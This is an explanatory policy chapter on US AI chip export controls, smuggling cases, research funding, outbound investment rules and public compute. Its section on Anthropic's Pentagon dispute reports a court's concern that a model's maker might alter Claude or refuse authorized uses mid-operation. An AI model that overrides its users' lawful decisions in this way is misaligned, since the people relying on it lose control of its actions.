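In August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Nvidia and its American competitor AMD by letter that they needed licenses to sell their best AI chips to China. A general rule followed on October 7, requiring a license for any chip that had a processing rating of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, met both thresholds.

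The October 2022 rule also restricted the sale to China of equipment for making advanced chips, and it required American citizens and permanent residents to get a license before helping Chinese factories make such chips. These provisions were meant to keep China from making replacements for the chips it could no longer buy. The Netherlands had already kept ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China.

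Nvidia soon produced the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same with its next chip, the H100, and called the Chinese version the H800. The A800 and H800 were legal to export because each met only one of the two conditions. Chinese companies bought them in large numbers for about a year.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition on data exchange. It also began to control some chips rated below 4,800 if they had a lot of processing power for their size, since a buyer could otherwise link many small chips together. The new rule extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data center was. Nvidia responded with the H20, a much slower chip that fell just below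 the new limits.

### How the government rates a chip

The rating is called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H20 can do 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H200 can do 989 trillion, so its rating is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The B200, from the later Blackwell generation, can do 2,250 trillion, so its rating is 2,250 × 16 = 36,000.

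Multiplying by the bit length makes figures for different kinds of arithmetic comparable. Most AI chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the product is almost the same for both. The H200, for example, does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about twice its 16-bit speed. The rule uses the highest product. Manufacturers often advertise speeds twice as high by assuming that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, but those higher figures don't count under the rule.

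The table compares five chips with the 4,800 threshold from 2022 and the 21,000 threshold that BIS added in January 2026. The last column shows how fast each chip can read its memory, which the government now also limits.

| Chip | TPP | Compared with 4,800 | Compared with 21,000 | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | About half | Below | 4,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 4 percent above | Below | 2,000 |
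| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 3.3 times | 25 percent below | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 4.4 times | Less than 1 percent below | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 7.5 times | 1.7 times | 8,000 |

BIS evidently set both thresholds with existing products in mind. The A100 was slightly above the 2022 threshold, and the MI325X is just below the 2026 one. Manufacturers in turn design chips to stay under the thresholds. For large chips like the H20, the October 2023 rule applied from a total processing performance of 2,400, and the H20 is about 1 percent below that.

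TPP leaves out memory, as the rating for supercomputers largely did in the 1990s. This matters when a model answers users, because the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory to write each token (a word or part of one) for a single user. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that much 57 times a second and the H200 69 times, so the H20 writes tokens for a single user 83 percent as fast as the H200, even though its TPP is 15 percent as high. The H200's lead grows when the chips serve many users at once, because a chip can then use each reading of the weights for all of them. Still, a limit on TPP alone restricts training models much more than using them.

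### Country tiers and model weights

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it issued its most ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. This rule divided the whole world into three tiers, as the government had once done for supercomputers with four:

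- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could get chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, faced a cap of 790 million TPP each through 2027, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count toward the cap, and trusted companies could get separate permission to build data centers.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost completely shut out.

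The diffusion rule also controlled model weights for the first time. A company would have needed a license to send most countries the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. The rule covered weights because a Chinese developer with a stolen or transferred model would not need the chips to train it. The weight control was an early version of the one the Commerce Department applied to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

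On May 13, 2025, two days before the diffusion rule's main requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce them. Officials said the rule was bureaucratic and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class. They preferred to negotiate with one government at a time. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to a company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. At the B200's rating, 35,000 chips would total 1.26 billion TPP, well above the abandoned rule's cap for an entire country.

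The cap on chip exports to friendly countries was meant to restrict two ways around the controls on China. Smugglers usually need to send chips through a third country, and Chinese companies can rent chips in data centers abroad. But the cap also gave about 120 governments a reason to look for other suppliers, when the United States needed their cooperation to catch smugglers.

### The H20 reversals

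In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it also needed a license to export the H20 to China, citing the chip's memory and its connections to other chips. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July, after Huang lobbied President Trump, the administration said it would grant the licenses after all. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales to China. Lawyers doubted the arrangement was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law does not allow the government to charge for a license application.

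By then the Chinese government no longer wanted its companies to buy the H20. Regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws, which the company denied, and pressed Chinese firms to avoid the chip. The government also told data centers with state funding to use Chinese AI chips. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

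Within four months, the American government banned the chip, allowed it again and asked for a share of the sales. This gave Chinese buyers good reason to doubt that Nvidia could keep supplying them, which probably helped Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips.

### The January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the sales. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Officials had previously presumed they would deny licenses for such chips, but they now review each application on its merits if the chip was already on sale in the United States and has a TPP below 21,000 and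 a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, while Nvidia's B200 exceeds both the TPP and bandwidth limits.

The seller has to meet a long list of conditions:

- **Volume.** The total processing power of a given model exported to China may be no more than half of what American customers have received of that model since its launch. To send 10,000 H200s to China, Nvidia must have delivered at least 20,000 in the United States.
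- **American supply.** The exports may not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need for similar or better chips.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must check a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no better than the application states.
- **Customers.** The chips may not go to military, intelligence or weapons users. The buyer must describe its security and how it screens its own customers.
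- **Remote users.** The seller must give BIS a list of customers in China and seven other countries, or with parent companies there, who will rent the chips over the Internet. A cloud company may not pass on weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license, unless BIS agrees.

The testing requirement also helps the government collect its 25 percent. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and a direct shipment from there to China would still face a presumption of denial, because the new policy applies only to exports from the United States. The chips therefore have to come to the United States first. On January 14, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, with exemptions for those that stay in American data centers and for several other uses. The tariff on a $30,000 chip that enters the country for testing and then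 goes on to China is $7,500. This is legal because the government is taxing the chip as an import, even though it will be exported.

The conditions vary widely in strength. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed reliably, and Nvidia knows how many it has sold. But the ban on military use depends mostly on what a Chinese buyer tells an American seller. Chinese companies may have to cooperate with their country's armed forces, and a chip's specifications don't show what it is used to compute. The volume cap is also looser than it seems for an older product. The H200 had been on sale since 2024, so Nvidia could count more than a year of American deliveries toward its allowance from the start.

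The rules for H200s are also stricter for Chinese companies' data centers abroad than for those in China. A Chinese company's application for a data center in Shanghai can be considered on its merits, but an application for its data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, even though American inspectors would find the Malaysian site much easier to visit.

BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comments, as the export control law allows. The waiting period that Congress had imposed for supercomputers did not apply.

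### Few sales at first

The new rule did not produce quick sales, because Chinese customs officers reportedly blocked the H200 in January. In late February Nvidia told investors that it had American approval to sell small amounts to Chinese customers, but had not yet earned any revenue from these sales and did not know whether China would allow the imports. In March Huang said that Nvidia had licenses for many Chinese customers, had received orders and was restarting production.

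China's AI companies wanted the best chips available, while its chip makers needed those companies as customers. The Chinese government partly served both by letting in limited numbers of H200s. Because of these limits, an American license was no longer enough for a sale to go ahead.

### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the time, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia.

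The largest criminal case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two other men. They allegedly conspired to send about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing H200 and B200 chips to China (Fortune, 2026). One of the three, the company's general manager in Taiwan, was a fugitive. Prosecutors did not accuse Super Micro itself. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

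Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, so that the paperwork showed a legal customer, and then sent them on to China. They also allege that the conspirators set up dummy servers in a warehouse for auditors to count. An inspector who only counts the boxes in a rack can miss this, so counting chips helps only if somebody also confirms that they are real and working.

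Looser rules complicated these prosecutions. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department announced a guilty plea in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A defendant could now argue that a chip cannot be very dangerous if the government will license it and take a quarter of the price. The legal answer is that a license would have come with testing, screening and a named customer, all of which smugglers avoid.

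### Megaspeed and the December hearings

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Investigators suspected that some of the chips had gone to China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, quotes Nvidia's defense that it stopped voluntarily. The government had not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which is BIS's formal notice that a company needs a license to ship to a particular customer.

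The matter became a scandal in late 2026 over an undisclosed relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom some American officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang left Nvidia in November and returned as chief executive on the 23rd. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) noted on December 1 that public records did not establish that chips had been illegally diverted or that Alice Huang had worked for Chinese intelligence.

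House members questioned Huang in private for 11 hours that day. In his prepared statement he denied, to the best of his knowledge, that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang had agreed under oath by the end that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there, which he had previously denied. This admission did not concern Megaspeed specifically. The committee's Republicans reported that Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made, or why it had stopped the sales.

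On December 3 Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the chairman, Tim Scott, was as worried about Chinese developers renting American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as about smuggling. Huang said diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the company's "customer's customer's customer."

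Five days later the Justice Department connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case in a new indictment. It alleges that Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, worked with Liaw and the Taiwan manager to finance servers and send them to China (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Prosecutors say that the servers were for Megaspeed and its customers, among others, and that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. The indictment does not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part.

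Huang's defense has some merit. A manufacturer cannot follow every chip through three resales, and BIS could have cut off Megaspeed with a single letter. Meeks also wanted to know why the administration had not told Nvidia about its concerns. But Nvidia knew its direct customers much better than BIS did, and it earned money from every sale. Supercomputer makers in the 1990s could rely on visits by their own engineers, but a company that sells millions of chips needs a cheaper way to locate them.

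Huang also lost his security clearance because of the affair, at least for now. His Energy Department clearance had given him access to nuclear secrets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Huang held clearance allowing him access to US nuclear secrets until 2026*. It ended when he left Nvidia. The department had not restored it as of December 4, CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) reported. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called a new one "quite unlikely" in an interview quoted in Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026). The loss does not affect his right to run Nvidia, whose chip designs are not classified.

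### Chip rules in the defense bill

The scandal helped three bills that had been waiting in Congress. Lawmakers often attach such measures to the defense bill because Congress passes it every year. Senator Jim Banks had put his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, had not publicly supported the bills before December 3, the day Huang testified.

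The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The administration could still license the H200, so the ban would mainly stop the president from extending the January policy to better chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require exported AI chips to include a way to confirm their location. The MATCH Act aims to get allied countries to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking equipment. The defense bill that Congress released in December contains language from all three, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

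Location checks are the most useful of these ideas against smuggling. A chip can exchange signals with a server whose position is known, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, so it cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away. A smuggler could keep a chip from replying, but the missing reply would be a reason to inspect.

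### Effects on Chinese AI

By 2026 the controls had left China with much less computing power than the United States but had not kept its developers far behind. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch could identify, and China about 15 percent. These shares are rough because Epoch's list covered only a small part of the world's total and Chinese companies have reasons to hide what they own.

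China's own factories could not close the gap soon. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecast in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output of AI chips would have about 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, down from 5 percent in 2025. Huawei was making more chips, but Nvidia's output was growing faster. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories need more steps to print fine circuits and throw away more defective chips. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. These limits come from the controls on equipment and memory, which get less attention than the controls on finished chips but may have had a greater effect.

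Chinese models lagged much less than one would expect from these figures. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that they had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. A source in the December dispute over AI and cryptography cited estimates of 90 days. Leading developers increased their training compute about 4.5-fold a year up to 2024. If compute were all that mattered, a developer with a tenth as much as the leaders would be about a year and a half behind, because 4.5 to the power of 1.5 is about 10. Chinese developers therefore made up part of the difference by writing more efficient software, learning from published research and from the answers of American models, renting chips abroad, and concentrating their compute on a few large projects.

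DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models surprised American investors in January 2025, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule and could legally sell to China until October 2023. People who say the controls failed usually cite DeepSeek, but its success is better evidence against the first version of the rule than against limits on chips in general. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

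Supporters of the controls can point to similar statements since then. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, gave a Chinese company at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years. He said that serving existing customers used up most of his team's compute, while American companies could devote huge amounts to research. Compute also determines how many people or AI agents can use a model. A country whose best model is only a few months behind may still be unable to run it at a comparable scale, and test scores would not show that.

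Their best argument against selling H200s is also about quantity. If American customers had received a million of them, the cap would allow 500,000 to go to China, with a combined rating of 7.9 billion TPP. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. At roughly 12,500 TPP each, those would total 7.5 billion. The permitted exports of one older American model could therefore add about as much computing power in China as a year's production of Huawei's main AI chip.

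Opponents, including Huang, answer that the controls created the competitor they were supposed to prevent. He has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips fell from 95 percent to zero. Chinese companies that once wrote all their programs for Nvidia's chips now have to make them work on Huawei's. Their spending funds better Huawei chips, which Huawei can eventually sell to other countries as well. India's PARAM program, which followed American refusals, supports this view. Opponents argue that the United States is giving up revenue and influence for a delay of a few months.

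A weak point in this argument is that Huawei could already sell nearly every AI chip it made in 2026, and shortages of equipment and memory kept it from making more. Selling more H200s to China would therefore mostly have added to the country's supply of AI chips instead of replacing Huawei's. The Chinese government can also reserve part of the market for Huawei whatever the United States does, as it showed with the H20. Export controls probably speed up Chinese chip makers less than Nvidia suggests.

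The value of the delay depends mainly on how soon AI becomes decisive for military and economic power. If that happens within a few years, a chip shortage in China will matter a great deal, because China's own factories will not be ready in time to end it. If it takes 15 years, China may have its own EUV machines and a complete supply chain long before then, built partly because of the controls, and the controls would no longer limit its access to chips.

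## Money and computing time for AI

Chip controls restrict developers who can pay for their own hardware. A government can also set conditions for anyone who needs its money or computers, but the leading AI companies need little of either. Conditions on federal money therefore mostly affect universities, chip makers and military suppliers.

### Federal and private spending

In 1964 the federal government paid for 67 percent of American research and development, and business paid for 31 percent. By 2022 the government's share had fallen to 18 percent and that of business had risen to 75 percent, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) from NCSES, the statistics office of the National Science Foundation (NSF). NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* shows that federal funding nearly doubled after inflation between 1964 and 2024, but business funding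 grew roughly sixteenfold.

The government still matters more in the early stages of research. It funded 34 percent of research in 2022, excluding product development, and remains the largest funder of basic research, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

The best official count for AI is the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which separates programs devoted to AI from AI work inside other computing programs.

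| Fiscal year | AI programs ($ billion) | AI work in other programs ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 2.24 | 1.67 | 3.91 |
| 2025, estimated | 2.36 | 1.83 | 4.19 |
| 2026, requested | 1.83 | 0.99 | 2.82 |

The National Institutes of Health account for about 30 percent of the 2025 total, so a good deal of this money pays for medical research that uses AI. The council points out that actual spending tends to exceed the request, so the drop in 2026 may be smaller than it looks.

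Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total, up to $740 billion, is more than 250 times the federal request for AI research in 2026. The comparison is rough because the companies' figure covers buildings and equipment, some of them unrelated to AI, while the federal one covers research. No reasonable adjustment would close the gap, however.

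The president's budget request for 2027 would shift federal money from universities toward the government's own computers. It would cut the NSF by more than half, to $4 billion, according to George Mason University. It includes $1.2 billion for AI at the Energy Department, part of it for seven AI supercomputers (Government Executive, 2026). The Pentagon asked for another $4.2 billion to build its own AI infrastructure, a program that had no money the year before (Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*).

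### Research grants

The rules on AI grants mostly concern researchers' foreign ties. The government has used its grants to pause whole kinds of experiments in biology but not in AI, and the 1985 directive NSDD-189 discourages agencies from restricting unclassified basic research.

Under a law Congress passed in January 2021, anyone who applies for a federal research grant must disclose all other support for their research, including foreign money and unpaid help such as laboratory space. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign" foreign talent programs from receiving federal research awards. These programs pay scientists to move knowledge to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea on improper terms. Universities must also tell the NSF about gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from those countries.

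The best-known case involves Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had received more than $15 million in federal grants. He told investigators he had never taken part in China's Thousand Talents program, although he had a contract with a university in Wuhan for up to $50,000 a month. A jury convicted him in December 2021 of false statements and tax offenses. In 2025 he took a post in Shenzhen. As with Qian Xuesen 70 years earlier, the rules ended an American career and China gained a scientist, though Lieber had actually lied about his ties.

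Most cases never reach court. Science magazine reported in 2023 that NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists since 2018, most of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs. NIH did not need to prove a crime, because a university that wants to keep its grants has a strong reason to act on a letter from its main funder.

Some members of Congress wanted to ban collaborations instead of requiring disclosure. In September 2025 the House added the SAFE Research Act to its version of the annual defense bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who worked with people affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity", a category that covered many Chinese universities and laboratories. Writing a paper together or advising a doctoral student could count, as could collaborations from the previous five years. Universities and hundreds of professors objected, and the final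 defense law in December 2025 left the act out. Narrower bans exist, including one in the 2026 biology policy. Since 2011 NASA has also needed special permission to work directly with the Chinese government or state bodies.

As in biology, a researcher who moves to a private company escapes nearly all of these rules. Requiring disclosure is still reasonable, because a funder should know who else is paying for the same work. A ban on coauthors is harder to defend as a way to slow Chinese AI, since the papers would be public anyway.

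### Defense contracts and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon came to want no such limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's account, describes how the dispute developed:

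- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until February 27 to accept. The company refused on February 26.
- On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- On March 6 the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

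The Pentagon relied on two laws that allow it to exclude suppliers whose products could be used to sabotage or spy on its systems. The first, a section of the military code (10 U.S.C. § 3252), covers sabotage by an "adversary". The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage by "any person", so it fits an American company more easily. The designation covered all Anthropic's affiliates, products and services, and some civilian agencies also stopped using Claude (Mayer Brown (2026)).

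Anthropic sued on March 9, and had to bring two cases because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. A judge in San Francisco suspended the first designation on March 26 and ruled in August that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026)). But the federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the second designation, although it thought the company would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). It upheld that designation on September 25 by two votes to one.

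Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant a rehearing. Morse reasoned that the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

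The Pentagon had a sound reason to stop buying from Anthropic. A military cannot plan around software whose maker may refuse a use in the middle of an operation or change what the software does through an update. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract, which is very different from sabotage. Its lawyer told the appeals court that a government that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

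The lost contract mattered little to Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026 and which raised $30 billion from investors that month. The designation was more dangerous because it also barred defense contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. A large manufacturer with military and civilian business might drop Claude everywhere rather than keep the two apart. The designation restricted sales but left Anthropic free to train its next model. A developer that depended on military money would have been in a much weaker position.

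### Subsidies for chip makers

The CHIPS and Science Act also set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. A company that accepts a grant may not significantly expand chip production in China or another country of concern for ten years. Under the Commerce Department's final rule of September 2023, an existing factory there may add no more than 5 percent to its capacity if it makes advanced chips, or 10 percent if it makes older ones. A recipient can build a new factory there for older chips only if at least 85 percent of the factory's output goes into products used in that country. A company that breaks these terms may have to repay the whole grant. Recipients also may not do joint research with certain Chinese companies, or license technology to them, if the technology raises national security concerns.

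Samsung, which makes a large share of its flash memory in Xi'an, accepted the bargain in December 2024, when it agreed to take up to $4.7 billion for factories in Texas. If the Xi'an plant could process 100,000 silicon wafers a month and fell under the advanced rule, Samsung could raise that to 105,000 but not to 120,000. It may still replace old machines with better ones if it can get an export license for them.

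The condition limiting growth in China binds only companies that accept the subsidy, and a company will refuse if that growth is worth more to it than the money. Samsung's subsidy covered roughly an eighth of the about $37 billion it planned to invest in Texas. The condition probably changed little for the most advanced chips, because export controls already kept the best equipment out of Chinese factories. It mattered more for older chips, which those controls mostly don't cover.

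Later administrations can also change the terms of government funding. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion that Intel had not yet received, most of it from the CHIPS Act, into a stake of about 10 percent. Intel said the deal also removed the government's right to take back $2.2 billion it had already paid out. The government thus gave up some of the terms that had given it leverage over the company, even as it became a large shareholder.

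### American investment in Chinese AI

Outbound investment rules restrict private investment abroad and require no government spending. Since January 2, 2025, a Treasury program has restricted what Americans, and foreign companies they control, may invest in Chinese firms that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum computing. The reasoning is that American investors often bring contacts, advice and credibility as well as money.

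The rule in force restricts American investment in AI according to a model's purpose and the amount of computation used to train it. An American may not invest in a company developing a model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. The ban can also cover models intended for certain military and surveillance uses, however little computation they take to train. For other models above 10^23 operations, the investor may go ahead but must tell Treasury within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Final China Outbound Investment Rule*.

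DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, makes a good test. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers in the model) and each token of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the threshold for a ban. Under the computation test alone, an American fund could have bought a stake in the developer of China's most admired model and would only have had to report it. As with supercomputers, engineers learned to do more with less, and the threshold became outdated.

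Treasury does not approve deals in advance or give advisory opinions, so investors have to investigate the Chinese company themselves (Nixon Peabody's *US Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024)), which can be difficult. In 2025 Treasury reportedly questioned the venture firm Benchmark about its investment in the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that Chinese engineers had built. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rule did not apply, partly because Manus ran on other companies' models.

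The penalty for not reporting an investment can exceed the investment itself. In July 2026, the US Treasury fined an American company $200,000 because a subsidiary had put $92,500 into a Chinese AI and robotics firm without reporting it (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

The program first relied on emergency powers. In December 2025 Congress put it into statute with the COINS Act, which extends it to supercomputing and hypersonic systems and to countries including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Congress authorized $150 million a year for two years to run it (Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026)). The law lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it. Treasury must replace the 2025 rules by March 13, 2027, and they stay in force until it does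 (Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*).

On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed a replacement rule that would drop the computation thresholds and ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. The draft calls any such system a "super intelligence system," adopting President Trump's preferred term. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the draft also adds biotechnology, including most kinds of medicines. The rule would apply to investments above $50,000 but exempt many financial ones, such as stock purchases. Comments were due on December 7. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that had mostly relaxed technology controls.

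A complete ban is simpler to follow than a threshold, but it would also stop investment in a Chinese company whose AI sorts parcels or grades homework. Its effect on leading Chinese developers is doubtful. American venture investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook, well before any rule took effect. DeepSeek's founder has said that money was never his problem. The program received only about 100 notifications in its first 21 months, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That count understates the rule's effect because it excludes deals that the rule led investors to abandon, and nobody knows how many there were.

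### Public computing time

A government can also buy computers and let other people use them. In the United States, the main program for AI is the National AI Research Resource, which the NSF opened as a pilot in January 2024. Applicants must work at an American institution, such as a university, a nonprofit or a government laboratory. A start-up or small business qualifies if it has a federal grant. Approved research projects normally get computing time for a year, and the pilot had supported about 600 of them by late 2025.

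The pilot is small. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, which is less than the four technology companies planned to spend every two days in 2026. The pilot instead combines time on existing public machines with donations. Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and software, Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI up to $1 million in credits. Academics who hoped to depend less on these companies therefore still partly rely on them.

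The Energy Department has far more computing power. One of its older programs, INCITE, distributes up to 60 percent of the time on its largest open supercomputers. Companies and foreign researchers can apply, and experts judge the proposals on scientific merit. A typical award on the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee is at least 500,000 node-hours, or about two days' use of the whole machine.

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which is meant to combine the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for training AI models and running AI agents. The department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The order requires the "highest standards of vetting" for outside users and compliance with classification and export control rules. A scientist may therefore need to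 pass a security check to use a government supercomputer, even for work that would not require a check on rented computers.

Britain's equivalent, the AI Research Resource, centers on Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers and smaller companies based in Britain can apply. The entry-level route has offered up to 10,000 chip-hours, and larger projects compete for more. The government plans to increase the resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030. Leading developers increased their training compute 4.5-fold a year up to 2024. At that pace, a twentyfold increase would take them two years.

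Chinese cities often subsidize computer rental instead. Under a policy from late 2024, Shenzhen refunds up to half the cost of renting computing power to train large models, or 60 percent for start-ups, to a maximum of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). DeepSeek put the rental cost of V3's final training at $5.6 million, so the maximum refund could cover a quarter of the rental cost of a similar training run. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that some local governments had also cut electricity bills by up to half, but only for data centers that used Chinese chips.

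### How much public computers can widen access

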